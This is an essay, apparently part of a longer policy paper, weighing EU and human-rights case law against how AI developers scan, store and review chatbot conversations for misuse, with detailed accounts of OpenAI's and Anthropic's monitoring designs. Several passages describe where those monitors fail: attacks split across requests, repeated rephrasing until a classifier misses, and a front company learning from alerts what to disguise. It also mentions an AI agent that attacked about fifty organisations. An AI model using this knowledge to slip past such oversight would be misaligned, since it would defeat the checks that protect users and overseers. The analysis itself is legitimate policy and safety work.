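The size of a harm cannot settle the matter alone, as the objection says, but it would be strange to ignore the difference between a pandemic and a stolen credit card. That difference counts in the last step of the proportionality test, the balance. Before that step, the developer must show that the scan works and that no milder measure would be enough, however terrible the harm. If the head teacher in the school-bag example feared a gun instead of more stolen phones, searching eight hundred bags would be easier to defend. The head would still need some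 reason to think there was a gun and that it might be in a bag.

The conditions that the EU's Court of Justice sets for general data retention on national-security grounds could be adapted to scanning AI conversations. Where the Court requires a genuine threat to the state, a developer would need evidence that a particular model can give real help with a weapon, and would have to reassess that evidence when the model or the threat changes. The Court also bars reusing data for a less important purpose. By analogy, a developer that scans everyone's conversations because of bioweapons should not use that scan to find people who break minor rules.

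When the harm is extreme and rare, nearly every flag will be false, so the developer should prefer responses that do little damage when they are wrong. Wrongly blocking an answer does less damage than wrongly inspecting someone's account. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers that block dangerous biological answers as they appear. It had put less effort into searching conversations afterwards, which it had not found "actionable enough to prioritize". By September, after the chikungunya investigation and with stronger models on sale, Anthropic considered stored data and checks on users' identity and institutions necessary too. It may be right, but the need for storage requires separate evidence, because blocking can work without stored data.

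Fraud is common, so a classifier's flags are more likely to be correct, and people are already losing money to it. The Cambodian network may have approached hundreds of targets, and its members' messages mentioned individuals who lost thousands of dollars, although OpenAI could not verify this. But banks, messaging companies and victims can also report fraud, and a court can sometimes order the money returned. A developer therefore has less reason to keep or read the conversations of people it does not suspect. The possibility of a pandemic can justify automatically checking every conversation with a model capable of helping to cause one, if the check has been shown to work. To search the same conversations for fraud, the developer has to show that the fraud it would prevent justifies the intrusion.

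## Choosing whom and what to scan

A developer that cannot justify searching every conversation for fraud could search only some of them. It would need a targeting criterion, which is a stated rule for choosing which conversations a system scans, keeps or shows to a reviewer. An example is "accounts that have twice asked for working ransomware". "Accounts that seem suspicious" is too vague to be a criterion because two employees could disagree about the same account.

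The EU's Court of Justice requires a state's targeting criteria to be objective, meaning that they rest on facts someone else can check. The criteria must also not discriminate, and they must link the data to the aim. A rule meant to find hackers that selected everyone who writes to a chatbot in Russian would be objective, but it would discriminate and would mostly select people who have nothing to do with hacking. The Court wrote these requirements for governments, but a regulator might use them as a guide when applying the GDPR to an AI company.

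### People, places and times

In 2020 the CJEU listed the criteria that states may use when they require phone companies to keep traffic and location data. It explained them more fully in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Irish murder case. Ireland's Supreme Court had thought that only general retention worked against serious crime. The CJEU replied that the Irish court had understood targeting too narrowly, because a state does not have to know in advance who will commit a crime or where.

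A state may target people who are under investigation or surveillance, or who have a conviction for serious crime and a high risk of reoffending. It may also target an area because of its average rate of serious crime, even if the police have no sign that anyone there is planning an offence. Airports, stations, ports and tollbooths can qualify because of the type of place they are, and the phone company may then have to keep the data of everyone who passes through with a phone. Each order needs a time limit, and the authorities must change the areas when the reasons for choosing them change.

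After a crime, a quick freeze can also cover the data of the victim and of people the victim had been in touch with. Most of these contacts will be innocent, but the records may help explain what happened.

National legislatures can set other criteria, as long as these do not amount to general retention. The Court added that a state cannot keep everyone's data just because it has difficulty defining targets.

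The judges were too confident in calling the average crime rate "entirely unconnected" with discriminatory factors. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a map of recorded crime partly shows where they have already looked. An AI developer would have the same problem if it chose its targets based on its own past bans.

### Screening every air passenger

Retention criteria determine whose data a company keeps. The screening in the Court's airline passenger cases is closer to what a classifier does, because software checks every passenger and the criteria determine who is examined further.

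Airlines create a passenger name record for each booking, with the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. The CJEU's *Opinion 1/15* (2017) examined a draft agreement under which the EU would send these records to Canada. Before each flight landed, Canadian computers would compare the records with databases and with models of what a dangerous traveller's booking looks like.

The Court held that such models must be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious cross-border crime. The databases had to be up to date and limited to those Canada used against such crimes. A person had to re-examine each hit before anyone acted against the passenger, and the two sides had to review the models using statistics and research.

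The judges accepted that the screening could help. They cited Canadian figures showing 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one in 157,000. They did not ask how many of those arrested would have been stopped by border guards anyway.

Five years later, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights group challenged the EU's own law on passenger records. The CJEU (2022) described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, but upheld the law after interpreting it narrowly:

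- People must fix the criteria in advance. This excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review.
- The criteria may not use ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Neutral wording is no defence if it puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage. How someone books and travels is a permissible criterion.
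- The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as facts that point to guilt.
- The authorities must review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.
- An official must check every hit against clear, objective standards, and the official's conclusion takes priority over the computer's.
- The unit that runs the screening must keep records so that others can check whether it acted lawfully.

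In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out on review to be false positives. The Court thought this made the system less effective but not useless, because officials caught the mistakes. It set no maximum error rate, but a state has to count its errors to know whether they are falling. AI developers seldom publish such counts.

### Could a neural network pass?

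Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. Nobody writes down their criteria one by one, which seems to conflict with the rule that people must fix those criteria in advance.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on how broadly the ban on self-learning systems is read. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the passenger ruling, describes the Court's language as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. On that reading, a network that learned its criteria from examples is suspect even if it never changes again. A narrower reading fits the Court's words better, because they concern systems that can modify themselves without human intervention or review. Under that reading, a developer could comply by freezing each version of a classifier, testing it,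 and having a named person approve every update. A classifier that Anthropic makes by giving Claude written instructions comes closest to meeting the rule, because anyone with access can read the instructions, although they can't see how the model applies them.

A frozen network is still opaque. The Court worried that nobody might be able to work out why a program had produced a hit, which would leave the passenger unable to challenge it as discriminatory. A hit on a conversation is easier to justify than one on a flight booking, because if the classifier flags a request for ransomware, the reviewer can read the request and give independent reasons for calling it dangerous. However, the reviewer does not see the conversations that the classifier let through, and so cannot tell whether it fails to flag the same request from other people. The developer would have to test for this, for example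 by submitting the same question in Arabic and in English, or with and without a mention of a mosque, and comparing the scores.

A frozen, well-tested network whose results are reviewed by a human could probably satisfy the Court's rules on criteria, but the data are the bigger obstacle. The Court found that passenger screening left the essence of privacy intact partly because the records covered only air travel and the law prohibited the processing of sensitive data. In *Opinion 1/15*, the Court also objected to a field for "general remarks" because nothing limited what airline staff could type into it. Chatbot conversations consist entirely of free text, and much of it is sensitive.

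### Five ways to narrow the scan

| What the developer targets | Whom it spares | What it misses | Whom it burdens unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models: only those that could seriously help with an attack | Users of weaker models | Fraud, harassment and other misuse that needs no advanced model | People who use a strong model for ordinary work |
| Subjects, such as biology or hacking | People who ask about anything else, after a first check | Disguised requests and tasks split into harmless-looking pieces | Virologists, nurses, security testers, crime writers |
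| Account behaviour, such as a hidden location or links to a banned account | Most users, without any analysis of what they write | New accounts and careful offenders | People who hide their location for privacy, or share a connection with an offender |
| Unverified users, with lighter monitoring for those who prove who they are | Professionals with an employer to vouch for them | Dishonest insiders and stolen accounts | Students, independent researchers, people with good reason to stay anonymous |
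| A random sample | Nearly everyone | Nearly all rare misuse | Whoever the draw picks, since nothing they did explains the choice |

Capability is the easiest of these to state and to check, because developers test their models before releasing them. It is also clearly linked to the aim, since there is little reason to look for people building a weapon with a model that cannot help them. Anthropic uses capability to decide which business customers must accept 30 days of storage. But models improve, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover almost everyone, much as Belgium's "targeted" areas came to cover most of the country.

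Targeting by subject can limit the second check, storage and human reading to conversations about, for example, virology, but the first check still covers conversations on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and break-ups.

Monitoring based on behaviour fits best with the passenger ruling, in which the Court preferred conduct to personal characteristics. But it works badly against a first offence, which is a serious gap if that offence involves a pathogen.

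A random sample fails the Court's requirement of a link between the data and the aim, and it is a poor way to catch people misusing the system. If a developer checked 1% of conversations, a user with one dangerous conversation would have a 1% chance of being in the sample, and a user with 50 would have only about a 40% chance. But a sample of unflagged conversations can show how much misuse a classifier overlooks, which the developer cannot learn from flagged conversations alone. The developer could reduce the intrusion by asking for volunteers, though criminals are unlikely to volunteer.

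### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

In practice developers combine these criteria. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra automated safeguards for API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The company therefore selects first by capability, then by subject, since the software looks for signs of suspicious hacking activity, and by behaviour, since it can cut off an account when the activity passes certain thresholds.

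Suppose a security firm tests banks' defences by trying to break into their networks, with the banks' permission. An employee asks an AI model for code that exploits a flaw in a bank's login page. The request would look the same if the bank had not given permission. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems still need calibration and may occasionally flag legitimate security work, though it expects to affect only a small portion of traffic.

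If the firm attaches a separate identifier to each employee's requests, OpenAI can suspend a single employee after human review and warnings. Otherwise, all forty may lose access. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period and tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may also block individual requests.

The identifiers protect the other thirty-nine employees, but they also let OpenAI tell which requests came from the same person. More precise targeting often requires the company to know more about people so that it can leave most of them alone.

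The firm could also apply for trusted access, a programme OpenAI now calls Daybreak. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out three levels. Everyone got the standard model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got "more precise safeguards" for work such as analysing malware, and a specialist model was available for authorised attacks like the firm's. Daybreak has two tiers for approved users, Blue and Red, and Red requires separate approval. Among other requirements, individuals OpenAI approves must verify their identity and use hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in.

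Approved testers give OpenAI more personal information and get fewer refusals in return, but no promise of more privacy. OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards to them, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that their usage is still monitored. Approval also does not automatically bring zero data retention (ZDR).

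OpenAI has a reason to keep monitoring verified testers, because a thief with a tester's account could use the model to find unknown software flaws and tell nobody. According to Channel Insider, GPT-5.6-Cyber reportedly found two such flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and an attacker could have chained them together. Google later fixed one. A developer could still lighten monitoring for testers who pass an identity check by switching off the hacking classifier and keeping the one for biology. OpenAI does not offer this option in its public descriptions of Daybreak.

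The CJEU does not object to identity checks in themselves, and said in *G.D.* that states may require people to show official documents when they buy a prepaid SIM card. But the shop that checks the documents does not listen to the calls, whereas a chatbot company that checked every user's passport would hold both their names and their conversations. People who now use a made-up name to ask about an abortion or an abusive husband would lose that protection.

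### The circularity objection

Developers can object that such targeting starts too late, because they cannot know which conversations are dangerous until software has processed them, and that people could hide misuse in any group they exempt. Britain made much the same argument for bulk interception at the European Court of Human Rights, and Judge Pinto de Albuquerque called it circular.

The Court of Justice has accepted the argument in one setting, the screening of flights into and out of the EU. In the passenger case, it reasoned that the screening was meant to find dangerous people whom nobody yet suspected, and that leaving out some travellers or countries of origin would defeat that purpose and show criminals how to avoid the checks. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) called it regrettable that the law survived.

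The Court rejected blanket screening of flights within the EU unless a member state faces a terrorist threat that meets much the same conditions as those for general data retention. Otherwise, the state must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports, have indications that justify each choice, and review the list regularly. The circularity argument also applies to these flights, since criminals take them too, but the Court did not think it strong enough to justify checking every passenger on every flight.

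An AI developer could draw a similar line. A model that can give real help with a biological weapon would be like the external border, where checking everyone makes sense because the danger is serious and an exemption would be easy to exploit. Ordinary chat with a weaker model would be like a flight from Lyon to Milan. The analogy favours developers more than it should, since a conversation reveals much more than a booking, but it shows that a developer may need to scan every conversation on one product and not on another.

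A developer can also reply to the objection by screening in stages, so that the part that covers everyone does as little as possible:

1. A small classifier scores each message as the model answers it. It looks only for a short list of severe harms, and it discards the score and keeps no copy if the score is low.
2. A high score allows a stronger classifier to analyse the rest of that conversation. If this one finds nothing, it too leaves no record.
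3. If the second classifier agrees with the first, the company may store the conversation and show it to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer needs a stated reason to open the user's other conversations.

A chemistry teacher's question about which household products give off poisonous gas might score high at the first stage. The second classifier would clear it because the rest of the conversation is about a safety lesson for fourteen-year-olds, and no employee would learn that the teacher had asked.

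This is still indiscriminate scanning by the Court of Justice's standard, because the first stage analyses every user's messages, whether or not anything links them to a threat. The European Court of Human Rights would probably treat that stage as a slight intrusion. Staging limits the blanket scan to a step that uses little user data beyond what the model already processes to answer. Everything that could hurt the teacher (a file kept on them, a person reading the conversation, a ban) happens only after a criterion has singled out the conversation.

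The design depends on keeping the first list short, because searching for breaches of minor rules could not justify checking everyone. It also misses attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, because it discards low scores. Even OpenAI's thresholds presumably require some record of earlier signals. A developer could store a count for each account, which would reveal less than storing the text, but an innocent user would then have a count on file and no conversation to explain it.

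### Publishing the criteria

People can adjust their behaviour to a rule, or object to it, only if they know roughly what it is. Lawyers call this foreseeability. A security tester who knows exploit code may trigger a suspension can apply for approval first, and a patient who knows the developer scans for weapons may feel freer to ask about an illness. But the more detail the developer gives about what it scans for, the easier it is to phrase a request that the classifier will miss.

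The passenger ruling deals with this by giving different people different amounts of information. When the authorities act against a passenger, they do not have to reveal the criteria then, but the CJEU said they must make sure the passenger understands how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk. The screening unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria throughout, and the national regulator may inspect them.

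A developer could similarly tell the public which harms it looks for, in which models, and what may follow from a flag. A suspended user would learn which conversation was flagged and under which category. Regulators and judges would see the instructions, thresholds and test results. OpenAI already publishes some information about its cybersecurity checks, including which models they cover and what happens to a flagged account, but it does not publish the thresholds.

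Disclosing the categories a developer scans for does little to help evaders, since anyone who asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent already expects the company to be looking. Exact thresholds and test phrases are more useful to them, so developers have good reason to withhold these. But withholding them offers less protection than it might seem, because a determined attacker can send variations until one gets through, and error messages show which ones failed.

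The public list does have to be complete. In *Opinion 1/15* the CJEU found that one heading in the Canadian agreement was too vague because it ended in "etc." A developer's list that ended in "other harmful activity" would also be too vague for users to tell what the company was looking for.

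## How long conversations are kept, and who can read them

When a developer's software flags a conversation, the developer must decide how long to keep it and who may read it. Some developers also keep unflagged conversations in case a pattern emerges later. European courts have ruled on how long states may require companies to store comparable records.

### What the courts have said about time

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive partly because of how it set retention periods. The directive required every kind of data to be kept for at least six months, regardless of how useful it might be to investigators. It let governments choose any period from that minimum up to two years, without requiring them to base the choice on need or objective criteria.

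In SpaceNet, the Court ruled against the German law even though it limited storage to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. The Court considers storing such data a serious interference, however short the period, if the records allow precise conclusions about someone's life.

The same court has accepted a longer period for air passengers. An EU law let the authorities keep every passenger's booking for five years. In 2022 the court ruled that they could keep everyone's bookings for the first six months, to search for dangerous people whom nobody had suspected at the time of the flight. After that, they may keep a passenger's booking only if objective evidence links that passenger to a risk of terrorism or serious crime.

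Keeping flight booking records for six months was acceptable, but keeping phone records for four weeks was too long, so the length of the period cannot have decided these cases. A booking describes one journey, while a phone generates records about its owner every day. Chatbot conversations are more like phone records, and they also contain what the person wrote.

Even a short retention period also leaves recent messages on file for anyone who keeps using the service. If a developer deletes each message after 30 days, it always holds the last 30 days of messages. A woman who sends a chatbot ten messages a day has about 300 stored at any moment, and if she learned last Tuesday that she was pregnant, some of them probably mention it.

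Shorter storage still reduces the damage. A thief who copied a two-year log would get about 7,300 of her messages instead of 300, and a court cannot make a company hand over messages it has already erased. This helps a developer at the balancing step, the last in the proportionality test, but the developer must still explain why it keeps her messages at all.

In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights considered six months a reasonable limit for storing intercepted calls, but objected that Russian law did not require the authorities to destroy clearly irrelevant material at once. By that reasoning, a developer should delete a conversation as soon as it knows the conversation is harmless. Developers reply that they often cannot know, because a harmless-looking message may turn out to be one step in an attack.

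The GDPR lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no number of days, but the company must tell those people how long it will keep the data or how it decides.

### Current periods

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for the consumer versions of Claude, and OpenAI's developer documentation gives them for its API. Businesses can also use both companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service with its own rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes those rules.

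| Product | Data | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Chats the user deletes | Normally up to 30 days after deletion |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, some features | Saved conversations and files | Until the customer deletes them |
| Claude, consumer | Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
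| Claude, consumer | Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, consumer | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Claude, consumer | Chats the user allows for training, with identifying details removed | Up to 5 years |
| Claude, consumer | Feedback and the data submitted with it | 5 years |
| Claude's most capable models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some businesses |
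| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | Every prompt and answer | Up to 30 days, unless the model's maker approves an exemption |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Every prompt and answer | Up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some businesses |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Only what a classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days |

Several of these limits give only the usual period, such as 30 days, and users cannot work out the maximum because the exceptions have no end date. OpenAI may keep abuse logs longer if that is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Anthropic may keep chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy".

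Developers keep some data even under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover every feature, so if a firm's programmers use an excluded one, such as saved conversations, OpenAI may still store the firm's data. OpenAI may also hold encrypted working data from a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice.

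People outside the developer may also read flagged material. According to its list of subcontractors, OpenAI may share flagged content with outside companies that help with reviews, and their platforms keep samples only during the review. On Bedrock, Amazon staff may review flagged conversations with Fable 5 and 5.1, and Amazon says it does not share the stored text with the models' developer.

### A score that outlives the text

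If Anthropic keeps both a flagged chat and its safety scores for the maximum time, the scores outlast the text by five years. Anthropic's stated condition for keeping them is that an automated system flagged the chat as a violation, and its page does not require a person to have agreed with the flag.

A developer has some reason to keep records of old violations, because banned users return and these records may help the developer recognise them. The developer can also use old scores to check whether a classifier has become more accurate over the years. A score reveals much less than a conversation, so the man who asked about his father's morphine would probably rather have a thief find his score than his message.

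But once the text is gone, nobody can check whether the score was right. He could not show a reviewer that he was afraid of giving too much, and the reviewer could not look it up. The company will have replaced its classifier several times in seven years, so a score from 2026 may not mean the same as one from 2032. If the score comes with a category such as self-harm, it may also reveal something about his health.

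Errors add up over such a long period. In the earlier illustration of 100 million conversations a day, the classifier wrongly flagged about 100,000 of them. A company that kept those conversations' scores for seven years would hold about 255 million scores from harmless conversations. If it kept scores only for the 1,000 a day that also got past the second check, it would still hold more than 2.5 million.

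Two European rulings suggest how a court might react to long retention. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of a boy who was arrested at eleven and later acquitted. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the police treated people cleared of a crime like people convicted of one. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, the German credit agency, could not keep records of people's discharge from bankruptcy longer than the public register did, because the discharge was meant to give people a fresh start. SCHUFA had kept the records for three years, while the register erased them after six months.

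Neither case fits exactly, because DNA reveals far more than a safety score does, and a bankruptcy record is accurate, which a score may not be. But both courts objected to keeping an old record on someone who was entitled to be free of it. A user who was flagged by mistake has at least as good a claim to be free of the flag.

Keeping a misuse score for seven years seems defensible if a reviewer has confirmed a serious violation and the company also keeps a short note of what the user did. It is hard to justify if nobody has checked the flag. The company could delete an unchecked score along with the conversation, and if it wants old scores to test its classifiers, it can unlink them from user accounts.

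### The June rule

The argument about storage became a commercial dispute on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Only a limited group of approved partners could use Mythos, while anyone could buy access to Fable, which used the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic required every business using either model to accept 30 days of conversation storage, wherever it bought access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says the requirement overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention only by using older models.

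Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the models subject to the rule as those whose abilities are a substantial step up and create a higher risk if misused. By late November there were six such models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic justified the rule by citing espionage and data extortion as well as best-of-N jailbreaking. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations. The agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Anthropic adds that thieves sometimes use a business customer's login details, which is hard to notice without comparing the traffic with that customer's usual traffic.

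These examples show that a safety system needs some record of past conversations, but not that it needs to keep every conversation for 30 days. A best-of-N attacker can send hundreds of versions of a request within hours, so a log covering a few days would probably be enough to notice them. But in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert working on a biological weapon would need help over weeks or months, and a 30-day log could miss the beginning. Anthropic argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but in explaining the rule it does not compare 30 days with seven or 90.

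For the stated purpose of automated abuse detection, Amazon Bedrock keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but all traffic for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1. A regulator testing necessity would ask why keeping only flagged traffic is not enough for Claude. Anthropic could answer that when attackers split their work across requests, no single request triggers a flag, so nothing would be kept. That answer is good in principle, but a count of the attacks that only the full log exposed would make it much stronger.

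### Why customers objected

Many of the objections came from banks, hospitals and law firms, which have their own rules about who may see their records. Anthropic reports that adding another company to those trusted with sensitive data means notifying clients and changing contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that storage by the developer is also awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records.

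Under the first version of the requirement on Bedrock, AWS made customers switch on a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The setting instructed Amazon to keep their data and share it with the model's maker. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had switched the setting on for a whole account to restore their zero-retention settings, because the permission to share data remained in place after the models were withdrawn.

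Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, also declined. The foundation would have had to let its secret test questions be stored in Anthropic's logs.

Anthropic had written in an August risk report that the decision would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios reported, but it still considered the storage essential.

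### Two replacements in two weeks

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a business customer's requests while keeping the promise of zero data retention (ZDR). According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers.

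The next day, news came out that Anthropic would soften its own rule. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with Fable 5.1. Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of how Private Safety Processing works. An account at an insurance company asks on Monday about a weakness in another firm's software, and on Thursday about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from someone doing ordinary security work.

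1. OpenAI's usual classifiers check Monday's question by itself and find nothing wrong.
2. The question and the answer go into storage that the insurer controls. OpenAI keeps no copy.
3. On Thursday, OpenAI's automated system analyses the two exchanges together and detects what may be preparation for an attack.
4. OpenAI receives a signal with the category of activity and its severity. The insurer receives the full alert.
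5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account, although its staff cannot open the conversations. The insurer investigates using its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of them if it wants to appeal.

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for customers who do not want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would keep the text on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

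Enterprise Frontier Safeguards starts in much the same way. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by breaking into an internal database.

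When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case from the customer's own storage or has it sent to the team's existing software for security alerts. The team then opens the original conversations and works out what happened.

| | Private Safety Processing, with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
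|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who runs the software that analyses it | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on some of their services |
| What a flag produces | A category and severity for OpenAI, a full alert for the customer | A Safety Case for the customer, without prompts or answers |
| Who can read the conversation afterwards | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

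It is not entirely clear how long customers must keep the text under Anthropic's system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would continue, with the data stored in a different place. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window". If customers could choose a one-day window, the system would miss most of the slow attacks that Anthropic designed it to find.

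### Who hears about a flag

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, describes the original disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI as one about evidence. Gogia argues that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic's September design moved most of the way towards OpenAI's position. Gogia adds that zero data retention (ZDR) passes the work of an investigation to the customer.

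That is reasonable if the customer is a bank and the problem is a dishonest employee or a stolen key. The bank wants to catch the offender, and its security staff know which projects are legitimate. But it works badly if the customer is the offender. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers wrote. If it had received a Safety Case, it would have learned what to disguise next time.

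OpenAI's design handles this better in principle, because the company gets its own signal and can cut off an account without the customer's help. But it acts on a category and a severity level, without reading what the user wrote. An innocent customer can clear up a mistake only by handing over the conversations that ZDR was supposed to keep from OpenAI.

Anthropic partly relies on choosing which customers are eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and its real-time classifiers still check each request. Checking customers' identities is an important part of the safeguard, because a well-disguised front company would receive the alerts about its own activity.

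### Exceptions, and the position in December

If OpenAI uses its right to withdraw ZDR from a customer, it gives notice in writing and has two substitutes:

- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing**, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", is the encrypted log that people may review only if the law requires it. That exception makes sense only if someone, either OpenAI or the customer, can still unlock the log.
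- **Safety Retention** is for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store whatever its classifiers detect as a possible violation, and its reviewers may read it. OpenAI does not keep the customer's other conversations.

Safety Retention is close to the targeted storage that the EU's Court of Justice prefers, because it applies to a named customer, for a stated reason, and covers only flagged content. But OpenAI decides for itself when the reason exists, and its documentation does not specify when the arrangement ends. The exception for images flagged as possible child abuse material applies under every option.

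Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Kovacs (2026) reported it the next day in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Customers have to opt in separately to store the data themselves, to hold the keys, and to limit review to software.

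Anthropic calls the temporary ZDR a transition, limits it to customers' own internal business applications, and says it may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock it lasts until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will again store all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. OpenAI's documentation already lists Private Safety Processing as an option and refers to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

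### Staff and systems

In September, Anthropic promised "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", in a statement quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. This overstates the privacy of the new system. Under ordinary zero data retention, the developer deletes its copy of the text after the model answers, whereas the new system keeps the text in the customer's cloud account, where software supplied by Anthropic can access it later.

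The critics are right that hiding text from staff doesn't hide it from automated systems, although any chatbot has to process text to answer it. The important questions for a customer are what else the systems do with the text and what they pass on.

Both designs protect well against a curious employee of the developer, who has no conversations to open. They protect less well against other readers. A thief who breaks into the customer's cloud account may find weeks of conversations there, and someone suing the customer could ask for them. Neither company had addressed in August whether someone suing the developer could also obtain them. A log on the customer's servers is a less certain protection than having no log, which kept OpenAI's zero-retention customers out of the 2025 preservation order.

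The customer's employees may even lose privacy. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's chatbot how to report a senior colleague's drinking. If the hospital kept no log of its own, nobody could read the question later. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the hospital holds the text and the keys, and sets the access rules. Anthropic cannot read the question, but that doesn't help a nurse who is worried about the hospital reading it. The European Court of Human Rights' conditions for workplace monitoring, such as clear notice and a legitimate reason for looking at content, would apply to the hospital.

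The software's purpose could also change from detecting attacks to detecting breaches of minor rules in the same text, and a customer might not notice. Confidential computing could make such a change easier to detect. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a program can run in a sealed part of a processor, where the owner of the machine cannot read or alter the data. Before sending anything, the customer can check cryptographically that the sealed environment is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. This could show the customer that the developer is running the agreed program, but not that the program looks for the right things.

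An outside inspector could judge whether the barriers between users' text and AI companies' staff are effective. In the Hadopi case, the EU's Court of Justice required regular checks by a separate public body to confirm that the barrier between the databases worked. The AI companies' barriers serve a similar purpose, so a similar inspection would suit them. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit. A company's own technical paper explains the design but cannot replace an audit.

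### Summaries in place of conversations

Developers also want to know about kinds of misuse they have not yet thought of, and for this they may not need to know who wrote what. Anthropic built Clio for that purpose. The software works through a large set of conversations in stages:

1. A Claude model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. The system groups summaries with similar meanings.
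3. Claude gives each group a title and a description, again without private information.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few people, since a group of three might identify them.
5. Another automated check removes descriptions that still reveal too much. Analysts then see the groups, arranged by topic.

The 2024 paper on Clio tested it on almost 20,000 invented conversations, and Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, some of which had flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a weapon does.

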